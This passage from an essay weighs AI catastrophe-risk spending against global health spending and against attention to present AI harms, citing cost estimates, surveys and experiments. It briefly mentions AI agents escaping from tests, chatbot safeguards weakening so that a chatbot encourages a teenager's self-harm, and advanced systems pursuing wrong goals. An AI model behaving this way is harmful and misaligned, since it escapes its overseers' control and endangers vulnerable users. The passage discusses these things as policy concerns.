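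The comparison also holds only for modest sums. At $5,000 a life, $400 billion would pay to save 80 million people. That is nearly twice the number of children under five who die in a decade in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, which is about 43 million, or 4.3 million a year. Nobody could therefore spend the whole $400 billion on children's health at GiveWell's current price. As the cheapest opportunities are used up, saving each additional life costs more, and at some point a programme that saves lives for $16,000 each becomes the better choice.

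### Cheaper precautions, future people and smaller disasters

To match GiveWell's price, the full $400 billion programme would have to cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 1.6 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley put the total chance at only about 1.85 per cent. But a government can buy parts of the programme separately, and some of them could match that price much more easily. The table spreads Ord's estimates of each danger over the next century evenly across ten decades.

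| Part of the programme | Cost | Cut needed to match GiveWell | Danger this decade | Share of the danger to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $10 billion | 0.04 points | 1.05% | About a twenty-sixth |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.04 points | 0.51% | About a thirteenth |
| Pandemics | $300 billion | 1.2 points | 0.30% | Four times all of it |

On these estimates, AI safety research might well compete with mosquito nets, but the pandemic measures could not. Ord's pandemic figure covers only existential catastrophes from engineered germs, so the chance of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people must be higher, but it would have to be at least four times as high for the measures to match the nets. The result for AI depends just as much on his estimate. If that danger is 0.03 per cent, $10 billion can't match the nets even if it removes the danger completely.

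Counting future people can also reverse the comparison. Suppose that one in every thousand catastrophes of this size would end humanity, and that 100 trillion people could otherwise live in the future. Each catastrophe would then cause the loss of an extra 100 billion lives in expectation. The cautious estimate for $100 million would rise from 1,250 lives saved to 26,250, which is more than GiveWell's 20,000. This result assumes a future of 100 trillion people, and Thorstad's argument about later centuries is a reason to doubt that assumption.

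Preventing smaller disasters saves fewer lives for the money than one might expect. Shulman and Thornley think their pandemic measures would cut the yearly chance of another Covid by more than 0.2 percentage points. If another pandemic killed 15 million people, a cut of 0.2 points would save 30,000 lives a year for about $30 billion, or only about 100 lives for each $100 million. A rich country gains mostly protection from lost income and illness. That gives the American government a good reason to pay for the measures, but it doesn't make them the cheapest way to save lives.

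### Whose money it is

A donor who could give the same $100 million to either cause has to make this comparison. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is such a donor. It pledged $300 million to GiveWell's programmes for 2023 to 2025, and also funds work on AI and pandemics. For such a funder, a larger grant to one cause can easily mean a smaller one to the other.

The trade-off is less direct for a government. In early 2025 the United States froze foreign aid payments and ended many projects, and GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million to meet urgent needs that followed. Officials did not make those cuts to pay for protection against catastrophes. If Congress had funded Shulman and Thornley's programme, the money would more likely have come from taxes, borrowing or other domestic spending than from mosquito nets.

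However, diverting even a little money from present harms would matter. Suppose campaigners raise $100 million for the catastrophe programme, and some of it would otherwise have gone to GiveWell's charities. On the cautious estimate, the campaign loses more lives than it saves if more than a sixteenth of the money would have gone to those charities. On the preferred estimate, the threshold is about a third. Both thresholds assume that the rest of the money would have saved nobody, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower.

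Donors as a whole don't seem to have abandoned global health. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 financial year, 49 per cent more than the year before. But news of the aid cuts may have prompted some of those gifts, and nobody knows what people would have given if they had heard less about AI.

### The distraction argument

The dispute over AI is mostly about attention and political time. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, experts already worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing problems. The complaint became much more common in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk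 of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that experts had been warning for years about risks that are "real and here now". Nature's editorial that June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, described some of these risks. Autocratic governments use facial recognition to track and oppress people, and biased systems could deny people welfare payments, medical care or asylum. Nature's editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that such talk encourages countries to race for a supposedly all-powerful technology, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, leaving out people harmed by AI.

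At a conference that June, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, went further and called the warnings a diversion tactic by people who were themselves investing in AI companies. Her claim is about motives, while the editorial was mostly about effects, and either could be true without the other. An executive might exaggerate a danger to avoid regulation but accidentally persuade politicians to regulate. A sincere researcher might draw a journalist away from a story about people wrongly accused of fraud because of a faulty algorithm.

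*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes a different objection, that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. Covid was still spreading when the statement appeared, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It argues that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to executives who sign such a statement and carry on as before. But urgency depends on when work has to begin, which can be long before the harm arrives. If a danger is ten years away and the defence takes nine years to build, work has to begin within a year.

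*Nature and the machines* argues in reply to the editorial that an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong. That is a good reason not to tell people to stop discussing the danger, but it doesn't show that the discussion takes nothing away from people being harmed now.

### Does talk of extinction have these effects?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from articles and interviews. The argument is that talk of extinction has four effects, and that if it does, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. They doubt both that such talk has these effects and that the effects would show it to be a distraction.

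| Alleged effect of talk about extinction | Main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear |
| Executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Tobacco and energy executives did the same, usually by playing down risks |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | They also respond to present failures, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures |
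| Politicians legislate for future systems | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models |

The reply about investment is persuasive, since ChatGPT had plainly impressed investors before the warnings of 2023. The others are weaker. One company's response to an embarrassing product is little evidence of how the industry lobbies. California's laws on deepfakes show that politicians didn't ignore present harms, but they might have done more if they hadn't also spent months on the bill that the governor vetoed. Readers should know that one of the seven philosophers and researchers who wrote the paper works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023, though that doesn't make the replies wrong.

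Swoboda and colleagues' main objection to the second step is that attention isn't always a fixed quantity. Someone who starts to worry about losing control of AI may support stricter oversight of all AI, including systems that sort job applications. They accept that some distraction is possible and conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported", which is weaker than showing that they are false.

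A simpler version of the argument does not depend on any of the four effects. If people can think about only a few things at once and tend to notice what everyone else is talking about, dramatic warnings about extinction could distract them from bias and surveillance, even if no company intended it.

### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this version directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York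 Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. The P-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values because some of the 69 hypotheses they tested would otherwise look true by luck.

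| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
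| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, participants rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment found no such fall. Judging from its published P-value, it could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points but was unlikely to miss one of 0.4.

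In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fears about alarming headlines may be exaggerated.

This is good evidence about what people worry about shortly after reading the news, but the distraction argument is partly about which news they get to read. The control group read nothing, whereas on a real front page a story about extinction may replace one about a biased algorithm. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate both as serious, while a minister with limited time or a foundation with limited money has to choose. The experiments did not measure budgets or legislation, which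 matter most to people whom AI is already harming.

### Grants, searches and summits

There is some indirect evidence about money and politics. Swoboda and colleagues draw on a 2023 review in which Grunewald looked for signs that warnings about extinction had hurt organisations working on present harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to an institute that Gebru founded. Both grants were larger per year than the foundation's grants in 2021. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the warnings.

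These figures make a collapse in support for such work very unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made people more interested in everything to do with AI, so support for this work could have grown even if attention to catastrophe drew some of it away. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so the money given in August may reflect decisions made before the warnings.

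Attention to catastrophe seems most plausibly to displace attention to present harms when the two compete for politicians' time. According to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk from AI had become a subject of discussion in the White House, in Downing Street and at the European Parliament. When Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues find this natural at an international meeting, just as climate summits leave most air pollution to national governments. That is reasonable, and there might have been no summit without the fear of extinction. But because the agenda had only four places for risks, a session about one danger did take the place of a session about another.

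Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give reason to doubt that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns among the public. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

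A subject that moves so few people to act is unlikely to draw many campaigners away from other causes. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked ones may persuade some people. The survey was also done before the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed the ranking. Officials and donors may respond to warnings that don't move most voters.

Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger protection against catastrophe, and they conclude that campaigners should begin with jobs, children and mental health. In their data, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. If they are right, people who fear extinction may be among those who gain most from attention to present harms.

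### Measures that serve both aims

Attention to future catastrophe takes less from present harms if the same law helps with both. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues list measures that governments might adopt after a scandal about chatbots and suicide, including independent audits, liability for harm, tests before release and protection for whistleblowers. Mandatory incident reporting could also help with both dangers, though how well any of these measures does so depends on how it works.

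Incident reporting requires a company to tell a regulator when its system causes harm or nearly does. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself after weeks of conversation. A report would help the regulator protect other teenagers, and might also show that the model's safeguards weaken over long conversations, which would matter for a model working alone on a long task. The same office could receive reports of agents that escape from a test, which would make an early warning easier to notice.

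Audits for present harms and for catastrophic dangers can share staff and legal powers, but they sometimes need different tests. With the same access to a company's models and records, one auditor could check whether a recruitment tool rejects women unfairly and another could check whether a model helps users to make a dangerous germ. Passing one of these tests is almost no evidence of passing the other. If a government pays only for tests of bias, its auditors will have the legal right to look for catastrophic dangers but won't know how.

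Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for, so it is a good remedy for someone injured by a faulty system but a weak defence against catastrophe. Suppose a company worth £10 billion releases a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £1,000 billion of damage to others. The expected loss to them is £1 billion. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is £10 million, a hundredth of the expected loss. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no court to sue in. Lawmakers could require insurance, but insurers may refuse to cover such large losses, as Lloyd's does with severe state-backed cyberattacks.

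Trippenbach and colleagues admit that public anger may lead only to shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, that do nothing about larger dangers. They compare AI with the environment, where campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually combined to produce a lasting programme of laws, but they don't predict that AI will follow the same course.

### Where the aims conflict

Some measures help with only one problem. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning a model's training data. Removing racist or abusive material may make the model fairer, but it might do little to stop a more advanced system from pursuing the wrong goals. An engineer who spends a year cleaning data can't spend that year finding ways to control such a system.

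A halt to training larger models has the opposite limitation. It might reduce the risk from future systems, but it wouldn't affect the facial recognition cameras and benefits algorithms already in use. Laws that cover only the largest models leave a similar gap, because a small program can wrongly refuse thousands of people a loan. California's governor made a related objection to the bill he vetoed, saying it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive.

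Preventing catastrophe and reducing present harms can also conflict. If anyone can download an AI model, independent researchers can examine it for bias, and a hospital can adapt it without depending on a large company. But a criminal can also download it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. A government that bans such models may protect people from a rare disaster but also give a few companies more power over everyone else. More money or a longer debate wouldn't spare the government that choice.
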